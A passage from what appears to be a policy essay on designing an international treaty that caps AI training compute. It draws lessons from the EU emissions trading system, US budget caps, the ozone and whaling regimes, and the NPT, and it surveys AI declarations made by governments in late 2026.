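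On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed to slow the cap's decline. The annual rate of reduction would drop to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, so the EU would still issue allowances in the 2040s, according to the Commission's questions and answers. Leaving aside changes in what the system covers, the cap in 2040 would be between an eighth and a sixth of the starting quantity instead of about zero.

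The proposal would also allow more emissions in other ways. According to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026), the Commission wants to buy 260 million international credits for emission cuts outside the EU, starting in 2036. It also wants to bring in 250 million tonnes of carbon removals, meaning carbon dioxide that companies take out of the air and store permanently. The Commission says the removals would make more allowances possible and give industry "more breathing space". However, the proposal would also extend the system to the burning of municipal waste from 2031.

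The Commission argues that the existing rate goes further than the EU's 2040 climate target requires. S&P Global also reports a concern that industries with no practical way to stop emitting would have no options once the cap reached zero. Linklaters' *EU ETS* describes intense pressure from member states struggling with high energy costs.

In EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market*, environmental campaigners object that the change, by weakening the carbon price, penalises firms that invested in cleaner production. Öko-Institut's *Out of balance* (2026) warns that a higher cap could weaken the price signal and keep industry dependent on fossil fuels. Under a compute cap, a hold could similarly penalise a developer that reorganised its research around small models, to the advantage of one that kept its large-scale teams together and bet on the hold.

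None of this is law yet. Deloitte's *EU revises emissions trading system* (2026) expects adoption in the first quarter of 2027. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the change, and Council approval requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. The same procedure applied when the EU made the cap fall faster, so the voting rule favours neither direction. But the cap keeps falling if the proposal fails, so opponents of a slowdown can win by blocking it. The Commission also controls what goes to a vote, much like the Director-General in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft.

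The most useful lesson may be that governments accepted faster cuts while the end point was far away, then sought relief as the cap approached zero. A compute cap that falls threefold a year from 10^24 FLOP would reach the assumed verification floor in just over four years, so pressure for relief could come much sooner.

The EU system also lets a factory that needs to emit more buy allowances from one that needs less, and anyone can tell from the price how tight the cap has become. A compute cap limits each training run separately, so a developer who needs a larger run can't buy the right to it from another. Reviewers would have no price to consult and would have to rely on what developers told them about the cap's cost.

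### The cuts that were meant to force a deal

In 2011 the US Congress had to raise the legal limit on government borrowing, and it agreed to spending cuts as part of the deal. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Roundup*, the Budget Control Act capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets every year, until 2021, and was meant to save more than $900 billion. A committee of members from both houses was to find further savings. If it failed, automatic cuts would follow, a threat intended to encourage members to agree.

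The committee failed anyway. Congress then postponed the first cuts until March 2013 and cancelled two months' worth of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress passed further laws changing the limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* finds that, together, these changes increased deficits in every budget year from 2013 to 2021.

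The 2018 law shows how far the reversals went. The amounts below are in billions of dollars and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*.

| Spending limit | Defence, 2018 | Other, 2018 | Defence, 2019 | Other, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 spending, adjusted for inflation | 646 | 606 | 664 | 622 |
| Original cap | 603 | 553 | 616 | 566 |
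| After the automatic cuts | 549 | 516 | 562 | 529 |
| After the 2018 law | 629 | 579 | 647 | 597 |

In all four columns, Congress cancelled the automatic cuts and then went above the original cap. The limits were due to drop by $126 billion, or 10%, for 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*, but Congress passed a law raising them again first. That law also extended a separate set of automatic cuts, to permanent programmes, until 2029 (Driessen and Lynch, 2019, *The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019*). The extra spending came immediately, while part of the restraint was moved to years when many of the legislators who voted for the law would no longer be in office.

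Congress had also spent about $891 billion outside the limits by June 2019, through exceptions for war funding, emergencies and other purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* (2019). War funding made up 73% of that, or about $650 billion. The total almost equals the $900 billion that the caps were supposed to save, although the government would have spent much of it on wars and disasters with or without caps.

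In one sense the threat worked as Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts, because a painful default made legislators accept agreements they might otherwise have refused. But nothing obliged them to agree on what the drafters had wanted, and they agreed instead to get rid of the default.

Changing the act took an ordinary law, but most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so in practice a change needed a supermajority. Congress repeatedly reached 60 votes because the cuts hurt both parties' priorities and each deal could raise defence and other spending together. Reviewers would also easily reach ten votes out of 15 if a scheduled cut went further than nearly all of them wanted. The ten-vote requirement preserves a cap only while at least six reviewers still prefer the scheduled cut to the alternatives.

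The comparison has limits. Legislators who vote for more spending can see who benefits, but reviewers who keep a compute cap from falling may be accepting a risk of catastrophe. Fear of that risk could make some reviewers keep to the schedule, even though concern about the deficit did not make legislators keep to theirs.

### The board that never met

The Independent Payment Advisory Board resembled the combined rule in several ways. Congress created it in 2010 to slow the growth of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. It was to have 15 full-time independent experts (Cubanski and Neuman, 2017, *FAQs*).

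KFF's *FAQs* describes a three-year cycle that would have started with a forecast. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per person would grow faster than a target, the board had to propose savings the following January, and the government would carry them out the year after that. The board could not block the process by doing nothing, because the health secretary would then have to write the proposals.

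*The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (Hahn and Davis, 2012) explains that the law directed the health secretary to carry out the board's savings proposals. To prevent this, Congress had to approve another plan that saved as much, by a three-fifths majority according to *Goodbye IPAB* (2018), from the managed care journal AJMC. A deadlock would therefore have led to cuts, as it would under a falling compute cap.

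Nobody ever joined the board. Health organisations opposed it almost unanimously, and Republican politicians claimed it would lead to "death panels". Grealy, who represented a coalition of health companies, told a House committee that the board did not respect elected legislators' right to set Medicare policy (*Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, Grealy, 2017). Finke expects governments to object to an expert council on AI for much the same reason.

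*The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) reports that the House first voted to repeal the board in March 2012. It also judged that the board would probably have little effect on total Medicare spending. The effect on particular hospitals or suppliers could have been large, so they had more reason to fight the board than anyone had to defend it. Congress abolished the board in February 2018. Medicare's actuary had not expected spending to exceed the target until 2021, and the first savings would have taken effect in 2023.

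Congress abolished the board in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018. The same law raised the spending limits in the table above, so legislators undid two automatic cuts with a single vote. The lock on the board's proposals protected individual savings plans but did not prevent Congress from abolishing the board.

Medicare's costs were in plain view, and Congress could control them without the board. By contrast, if members of a compute treaty abolished their review body, they might have no other way to adjust the cap as training methods improve.

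### Where the loosening went

In all four cases, people who wanted relief from the cuts looked for the easiest way to get it. Under the ozone treaty, they mostly asked for exemptions, and some countries counted soil treatment as quarantine. US legislators could write new laws, and they also used war funding for this purpose. The EU proposal combines a slower schedule with credits and removals, which change how much a given cap permits.

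A compute treaty would probably follow the ozone pattern, since governments can't amend a treaty as easily as Congress can pass a law. Developers who couldn't obtain a hold would try the carve-outs and changes in counting described earlier. The review body should therefore publish how much compute each exemption allows and how much activity falls outside the count. Ozone negotiators had the quarantine figures only because countries had to report exempt uses too, and the panel still complains that some stocks go unreported.

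The cases conflict on whether a strong lock helps. The advisory board had the toughest conditions for loosening and was the only one of the four that a legislature abolished. The ozone treaty has required the same majority for loosening and tightening for most of its history, and its members have tightened far more often than they have loosened. This doesn't show that locks cause repeal, because drafters tend to choose a strong lock when they expect strong opposition, and that opposition may later get the whole scheme repealed.

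The ozone treaty began by requiring a 50% cut over a decade and became strict once members knew they could comply. The Budget Control Act, by contrast, threatened cuts so unwelcome that both parties kept voting to avoid them. This adds to the case for a moderate default over a tenfold yearly cut. However, a slow start is riskier for compute than it was for CFCs, because each permitted FLOP becomes more powerful as training methods improve, while the harm per tonne of CFCs did not grow.

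Congress could undo its own locks because it had the authority to replace them. Treaty members would have to persuade one another first, but a member that failed to do so could still refuse to comply, as Russia and China did when the sanctions on Iran returned. A compute treaty might therefore work better with a demanding but realistic legal way to slow the cap's fall. The yearly critical-use applications gave farmers such a route, and their governments stayed in the ozone treaty while the exemptions shrank.

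## Would states join such a regime and stay in it?

No government has accepted a cap on AI training, let alone one that other governments could lower against its will. The combined rule gives governments one good reason to join, because their rivals gain nothing by stalling. But it also lets eight of the 15 reviewers tighten the cap for everyone, and a government that objects needs ten votes to undo the cut, which is a reason to stay out.

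### Trusting the schedule instead of a rival

A government that wants large training runs can benefit from delay under a constant cap, but not under a falling one. Other governments can foresee this and may refuse to sign a constant-cap treaty because it would depend on a rival's goodwill at every review.

The schedule also lets a parliament see what it is voting on. But a simple majority can make the cap fall faster, so the parliament is approving a range of paths. Suppose the treaty forbids any yearly cut larger than tenfold, including the scheduled cut. A majority could then lower the cap from 10^24 FLOP to the assumed verification floor of 10^22 in two years, about half the time the schedule alone would take.

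A cap that falls by default addresses stalling but not cheating. The researcher Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that even a limited, conditional pause requires each side to give up an advantage now without knowing whether its rival has done the same. He doubts that the United States would accept a freeze it couldn't check in China, or that China would stop while American companies were ahead. Inspectors can visit a nuclear plant, but the data, methods and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy.

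Barnett is somewhat more hopeful. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI, but might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. He considers their refusal reversible, unlike progress in training methods.

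### Why a way out can bring governments in

A government that fears being outvoted may still join if it can leave. Suppose it values the treaty at 2 points a year while the cap suits it, and loses 5 points a year after a cut it opposes. It sees an even chance that the others will impose such a cut after three years. Over ten years, compared with staying out:

*no way out = ½ × (10 × 2) + ½ × (3 × 2 − 7 × 5) = −4.5*

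*exit after one year's notice = ½ × (10 × 2) + ½ × (3 × 2 − 1 × 5) = 10.5*

With the right to leave, a government signs a treaty it would otherwise refuse. But half the time it then leaves in the fourth year, and if it is a major AI power, the treaty may not survive its departure.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied a milder option, the escape clauses that trade agreements often contain. These let a government raise tariffs temporarily when a domestic industry is in trouble. They show that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments can't predict domestic pressure. Governments will use the clause all the time if there is no penalty for doing so, but they will break the agreement instead if the penalty is too large.

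In the example, suppose the government can opt out of the hated cut for two years, losing 1 point a year, and that by then its companies have adjusted and it values the treaty at 2 points again.

*paid escape = ½ × (10 × 2) + ½ × (3 × 2 − 2 × 1 + 5 × 2) = 17*

A government that uses a trade treaty's escape clause does better than it would by leaving, and the other members keep it in the treaty. But a temporary tariff does little lasting damage once it ends, whereas a model trained during a two-year escape from a compute cap exists permanently. An escape clause for compute would therefore have to be much narrower than those in trade treaties, like the exemption for a single named run described earlier.

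Governments may also want to try a rule before they commit to it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that don't know in advance how an agreement will divide the gains. They can sign for a limited time, learn how it works, and then renegotiate. One example in the paper is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted it to last forever, while countries such as Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently. They settled on 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

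The wording of that compromise is useful for a compute treaty. It required a majority of NPT members to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend the treaty forever or for one or more fixed periods. Expiry was not an option, so the drafters had given the treaty a trial period without allowing a deadlock to end it.

### Few members or many?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states mostly keep their treaties because many treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. A deep agreement, one that makes its members change their behavior substantially, gives them more reason to cheat and therefore needs stronger enforcement.

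*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) argued that multilateral agreements should begin with the few states that want them most. Reluctant states weaken the terms if they join at the start, so the agreement stays deeper if the enthusiasts set the terms and admit others later.

This advice fits a compute cap badly. States keen on free trade benefit from trading with each other even if nobody else joins, whereas a compute cap gives its members little protection if a country outside the treaty trains the dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. So the treaty has to start with the states that have the most to give up, even if they have little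 desire to join.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) questioned whether admitting more members must weaken an agreement. Reluctant members dilute it only if every member must adopt the same policy. If obligations can differ, a newcomer with weak commitments needn't weaken anyone else's. The ozone treaty varied obligations by giving developing countries later deadlines.

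A compute treaty has to set the same cap for every country. If one country had a cap of 10^26 FLOP while the others had 10^24, developers would do their largest runs there, and people could copy the resulting models anywhere. Other terms could differ, such as how much each country pays for inspections, how many new chips it may buy, and how soon it must register its smaller data centres.

Drafters can also make sure that no country has to go first. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A compute treaty could take effect only once it had been ratified by the United States, China and countries holding a set share of the world's AI chips. Requiring a longer list of countries would be risky. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires 44 named states to ratify it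 and has never entered into force.

### The same cap, different losses

A common cap affects states unequally because their developers aren't equally good at using compute. Suppose methods improve fourfold a year in country A and twofold in country B, and neither country shares them. After three years under a constant cap, A's developers can use 64 times their original effective compute and B's can use eight times theirs. If the cap instead falls threefold a year, A's can use 2.4 times their original effective compute and B's can use 0.3 times theirs.

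The ratio between the two countries is the same in both cases, but B's effective compute shrinks under the falling cap. Without any cap, B could have made up for weaker methods with larger runs. Indexing the cap to measured progress could make this worse. If reviewers track the best methods in the world, the cap falls fourfold a year, so A's effective compute stays level while B's halves every year because of discoveries B can't use. Sharing approved methods with every member would fix that, but it would also spread those methods more widely.

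It isn't obvious which of the two leading countries would be A. Both the United States and China have far more chips than a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. The cap would therefore cancel much of the American advantage in chips, at least for training, and the two would compete on methods instead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their agreement. If American companies had the stronger models when China signed, China would have to stop while it was still behind.

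Countries without a frontier company have a simpler objection, which is that the cap would keep them behind. A newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP would compete with older models trained on 10^26 or more, so it would start a hundredfold behind in raw compute and be about nine hundredfold behind two years later as the cap falls. Even if efficiency tripled each year, the newcomer would stay a hundredfold behind in effective compute. The NPT also let the first five nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons and asked all other countries not to acquire any. Nearly every country signed, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

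### Forty years of zero catch limits

The closest test of a restriction that is hard to lift comes from whaling. Under a 1946 convention, the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits if three quarters of the members voting agree. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial limit to zero from the 1985–86 season. Members promised to reconsider by 1990. The limits are still zero because no proposal to raise them has won a three-quarters majority.

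New evidence didn't change this. The Commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission endorsed the method a year later but has never used it to set commercial limits. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the limits did not change.

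Countries that wanted to hunt found ways around the ban. Norway used the convention's opt-out, which exempts any member that objects to a decision within 90 days. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member. Iceland had chosen not to object, so it left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the ban. Several members refused to recognise the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

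Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Japan then killed thousands of whales in the Antarctic, relying on an article that lets each government issue its own permits for scientific whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under that article.

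In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and let members set catch limits by simple majority. The package was voted down 41 to 27. Japan left the following June and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also ended its Antarctic hunt.

The moratorium has worked well as a restraint. Commercial whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year around 1980 and about a thousand or fewer a year in the early 2020s. Some of that decline happened because whalers had already depleted many stocks and people had lost much of their taste for whale meat. Still, the ban has lasted four decades, most members have obeyed it, and Norway, which opposed it, stayed in the organisation because it could opt out.

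Such losses would harm a compute treaty much more. If Norway catches 500 whales, the other members' restraint still protects the remaining whales. But a single country that ignores a compute cap could build the model that the treaty exists to prevent. After leaving, Japan limited its whaling to its own waters, but a training run is just as dangerous at home. Demand for whale meat was also falling, whereas governments and companies want more powerful AI every year.

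The voting rules also differ, which should worry drafters. Whaling countries looked for ways out even after 78% of the votes cast went against them. Under the one-way rule, eight of 15 reviewers, or 53%, can impose a cut that takes ten votes to undo. Governments would lose more often and have less reason to think that nearly everyone disagreed with them.

A compute treaty should avoid three features of the whaling convention. It should bar any country that leaves from returning with a new exemption. It shouldn't let governments approve their own research exemptions. And if members promise a review by a certain date, the treaty should specify what happens when the review finds that a restriction is no longer necessary. The lower voting threshold described earlier would do that, since it applies once independent testers have confirmed that safety conditions are met.

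### A later vote may not be law at home

Even a government that wants to obey the reviewers may lack the legal power. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American court case about methyl bromide, shows why. Members of the ozone treaty had attached conditions to the 2005 exemptions, including the one on existing stocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then wrote the American rules, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the rules allowed more new production than the members' decisions permitted.

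The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the EPA. The Senate had approved the treaty and Congress had passed a law to carry it out, but the treaty's members had made these decisions afterwards. The court treated the decisions as political commitments that other governments could press the United States to honour but American judges could not enforce. It said that allowing an international body to create binding American law by a vote would raise serious constitutional questions.

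A reduction schedule in a ratified compute treaty would have a stronger legal basis in the United States than a later vote to accelerate it. If the Senate approved a treaty that divided the cap by three each year, and Congress wrote that schedule into law, an American company that trained above the cap would be breaking American law. If eight reviewers later voted for a tenfold cut, the company could argue that the extra reduction had no legal force until Congress acted. If that argument succeeded, other members would face the lower cap while the United States, with the largest AI industry, kept the higher one.

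Congress has already found a way around this for ozone. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, requires the EPA to speed up its own phase-out if treaty members adopt a faster schedule. Where the act and the treaty conflict, the stricter of the two applies. In effect, Congress wrote a one-way rule into domestic law in advance. It could do the same for compute. A law that set a maximum yearly cut and listed the permitted reasons for one would be easier to defend in court than an open-ended promise to obey the reviewers.

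Under such a law, if ten reviewers voted for a hold, the stricter American schedule would still apply to American companies until Congress changed it. Congress would probably want the law to follow holds as well.

China would have fewer problems of this kind, because its central government can adopt a new rule quickly. It is more likely to have difficulty with local officials. In the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported industrial pollution to protect their factories, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city whose best-known company is an AI lab could be tempted to protect it in the same way.

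### Six ways to win over reluctant states

| Remedy | What a reluctant state gains | What it costs the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from accelerations | It never faces a cap below the ratified schedule | Extra cuts may bind only small states |
| Withdrawal with notice | It can leave if the cap falls too far | Others must prepare for its exit |
| Trial period | It can test the rule before committing | Companies may wait for the trial to end |
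| Weighted votes | Large AI powers get more influence | Others may see no reason to join |
| Shared benefits | It gets access to AI it can't build | Leading states must pay |
| Pressure on non-members | Its companies face less unfair competition | Strong states can resist it |

Letting states opt out of accelerations but not of the schedule would answer two objections. A parliament would know the lowest cap its country could have to accept, and the legal problem in *NRDC v. EPA* would mostly disappear, because only the ratified schedule would bind everyone. How much this would weaken accelerations depends on who opts out. The whaling convention gives other members extra time to object once one of them has done so, which reassures governments that don't want to be left behind. For the same reason, if the United States opted out of a tenfold cut, China would probably follow within days. In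 practice, then, both would have a veto over accelerations.

It may be worth letting large states veto faster cuts to the cap. They would probably demand vetoes anyway, and this one does less damage when the cap already falls by default. A veto over the schedule itself would be much worse, since any state holding it could turn the treaty back into a constant cap.

Weighted voting is a possible compromise between vetoes and equal votes. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by economic size, and its most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16%. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. If votes were weighted by chips, the United States could therefore lower the cap on its own and block every hold, and no other government would sign such a treaty. Requiring a separate majority in each bloc,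 as the ozone treaty does, would protect large states without giving one of them control.

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal but makes it unattractive. A government may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, it remains a legitimate target for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

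A small country would think hard before leaving on those terms, and perhaps before joining, but a great power might ignore them. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete about thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP within the notice period if nobody intervened. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or placing data centres in third countries that could seize them. These would lengthen the breakout time but require even more trust at the start.

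A trial could last three years, the same interval Scher and colleagues set for review conferences. During the trial, accelerations would expire unless members renewed them. As under the NPT, a majority would then choose how long to extend the treaty, with no option to let it lapse. Companies would still have some reason to keep their large-scale teams together in case their government left, but less than if the whole treaty could expire.

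Countries that will never train a frontier model may care more about benefits than votes. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to shared computing clusters for socially useful work and having rich members pay much of the cost of monitoring. The team expects monitoring to cost the most at first, when few countries share the expense and many remain outside the treaty. Shared access would also weaken the complaint that the treaty locks countries into their current positions, but only if it included the strong models from before the treaty.

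Member states would put pressure on states that stay out by refusing to sell them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, banning imports of their AI services, and imposing sanctions if necessary. The import ban would protect members' own companies from competitors that spend nothing on compliance, which would weaken one of the main reasons those companies might lobby against joining. Denying chips would take longer to work, because non-members could keep using the chips they already have until they wore out or became obsolete.

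How well this would work depends mostly on China. The team points out that American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would leave everyone else with almost no way to make advanced chips. The same pressure has had mixed results against China. Amir notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American controls that were meant to prevent this.

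### Who had signed what by late 2026

Governments made several joint statements about advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. None included a compute cap.

| Date | Who agreed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Explore an international institution for standards and verification |
| 26 September | United States and China | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits |
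| 9 November | At least nine governments and several AI companies | Common testing, incident reports and ways to shut models down |
| November | United States and China | Humans stay in charge of major military AI decisions |

The first statement came closest to proposing a body like the one in this design. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Leaders from Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed it, as did those of Norway and Iceland, which may have more experience than most of how governments respond when a majority imposes limits on them. The United States and China did not sign.

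France presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says others could still join. By the next day, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had grown to nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

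*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth.

Some of the Paris commitments would still be useful to a compute treaty. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training. They would need these if a cap fell during a run. Signatories also promised to develop common tests and publish the non-sensitive results, and a review body would want both. But the declaration leaves safety standards to national authorities, so no signatory gave others any power over what its companies may train.

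The United States and China have held separate talks with each other. Wu reported that their September summit in Washington brought no major breakthrough, though they agreed on the incident channel and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Days earlier, Lim and Kok had described mistrust and competition as the main obstacles (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how their promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

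These agreements fit Amir's argument well. He recommends crisis communication between the great powers and human control over lethal force because each side benefits from them whatever the other does. A military doesn't want its own systems to start a war, and nobody wants to misread an accident as an attack. A compute cap is different because a government that obeys it while its rival cheats may end up worse off than it would be without a treaty.

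Scher and colleagues would regard the same agreements as early steps. They sketch a path in which the United States and China first make joint declarations, then set up secure lines of communication and tell each other in advance about large training runs, and only then negotiate a training limit. By this measure, the two governments had begun the second stage by late 2026. Advance notice of training runs would be a sensible next step, because neither side would have to stop anything and each could learn whether to trust the other's reports.

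States may have little time to agree on such a regime. Barnett warns that a treaty built around two powers becomes harder to negotiate as AI development spreads to more countries and fewer of them follow either Washington or Beijing. AI companies also gain political influence as they grow, and the public comes to depend on their products. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it takes effect, which would leave more hardware for inspectors to find.
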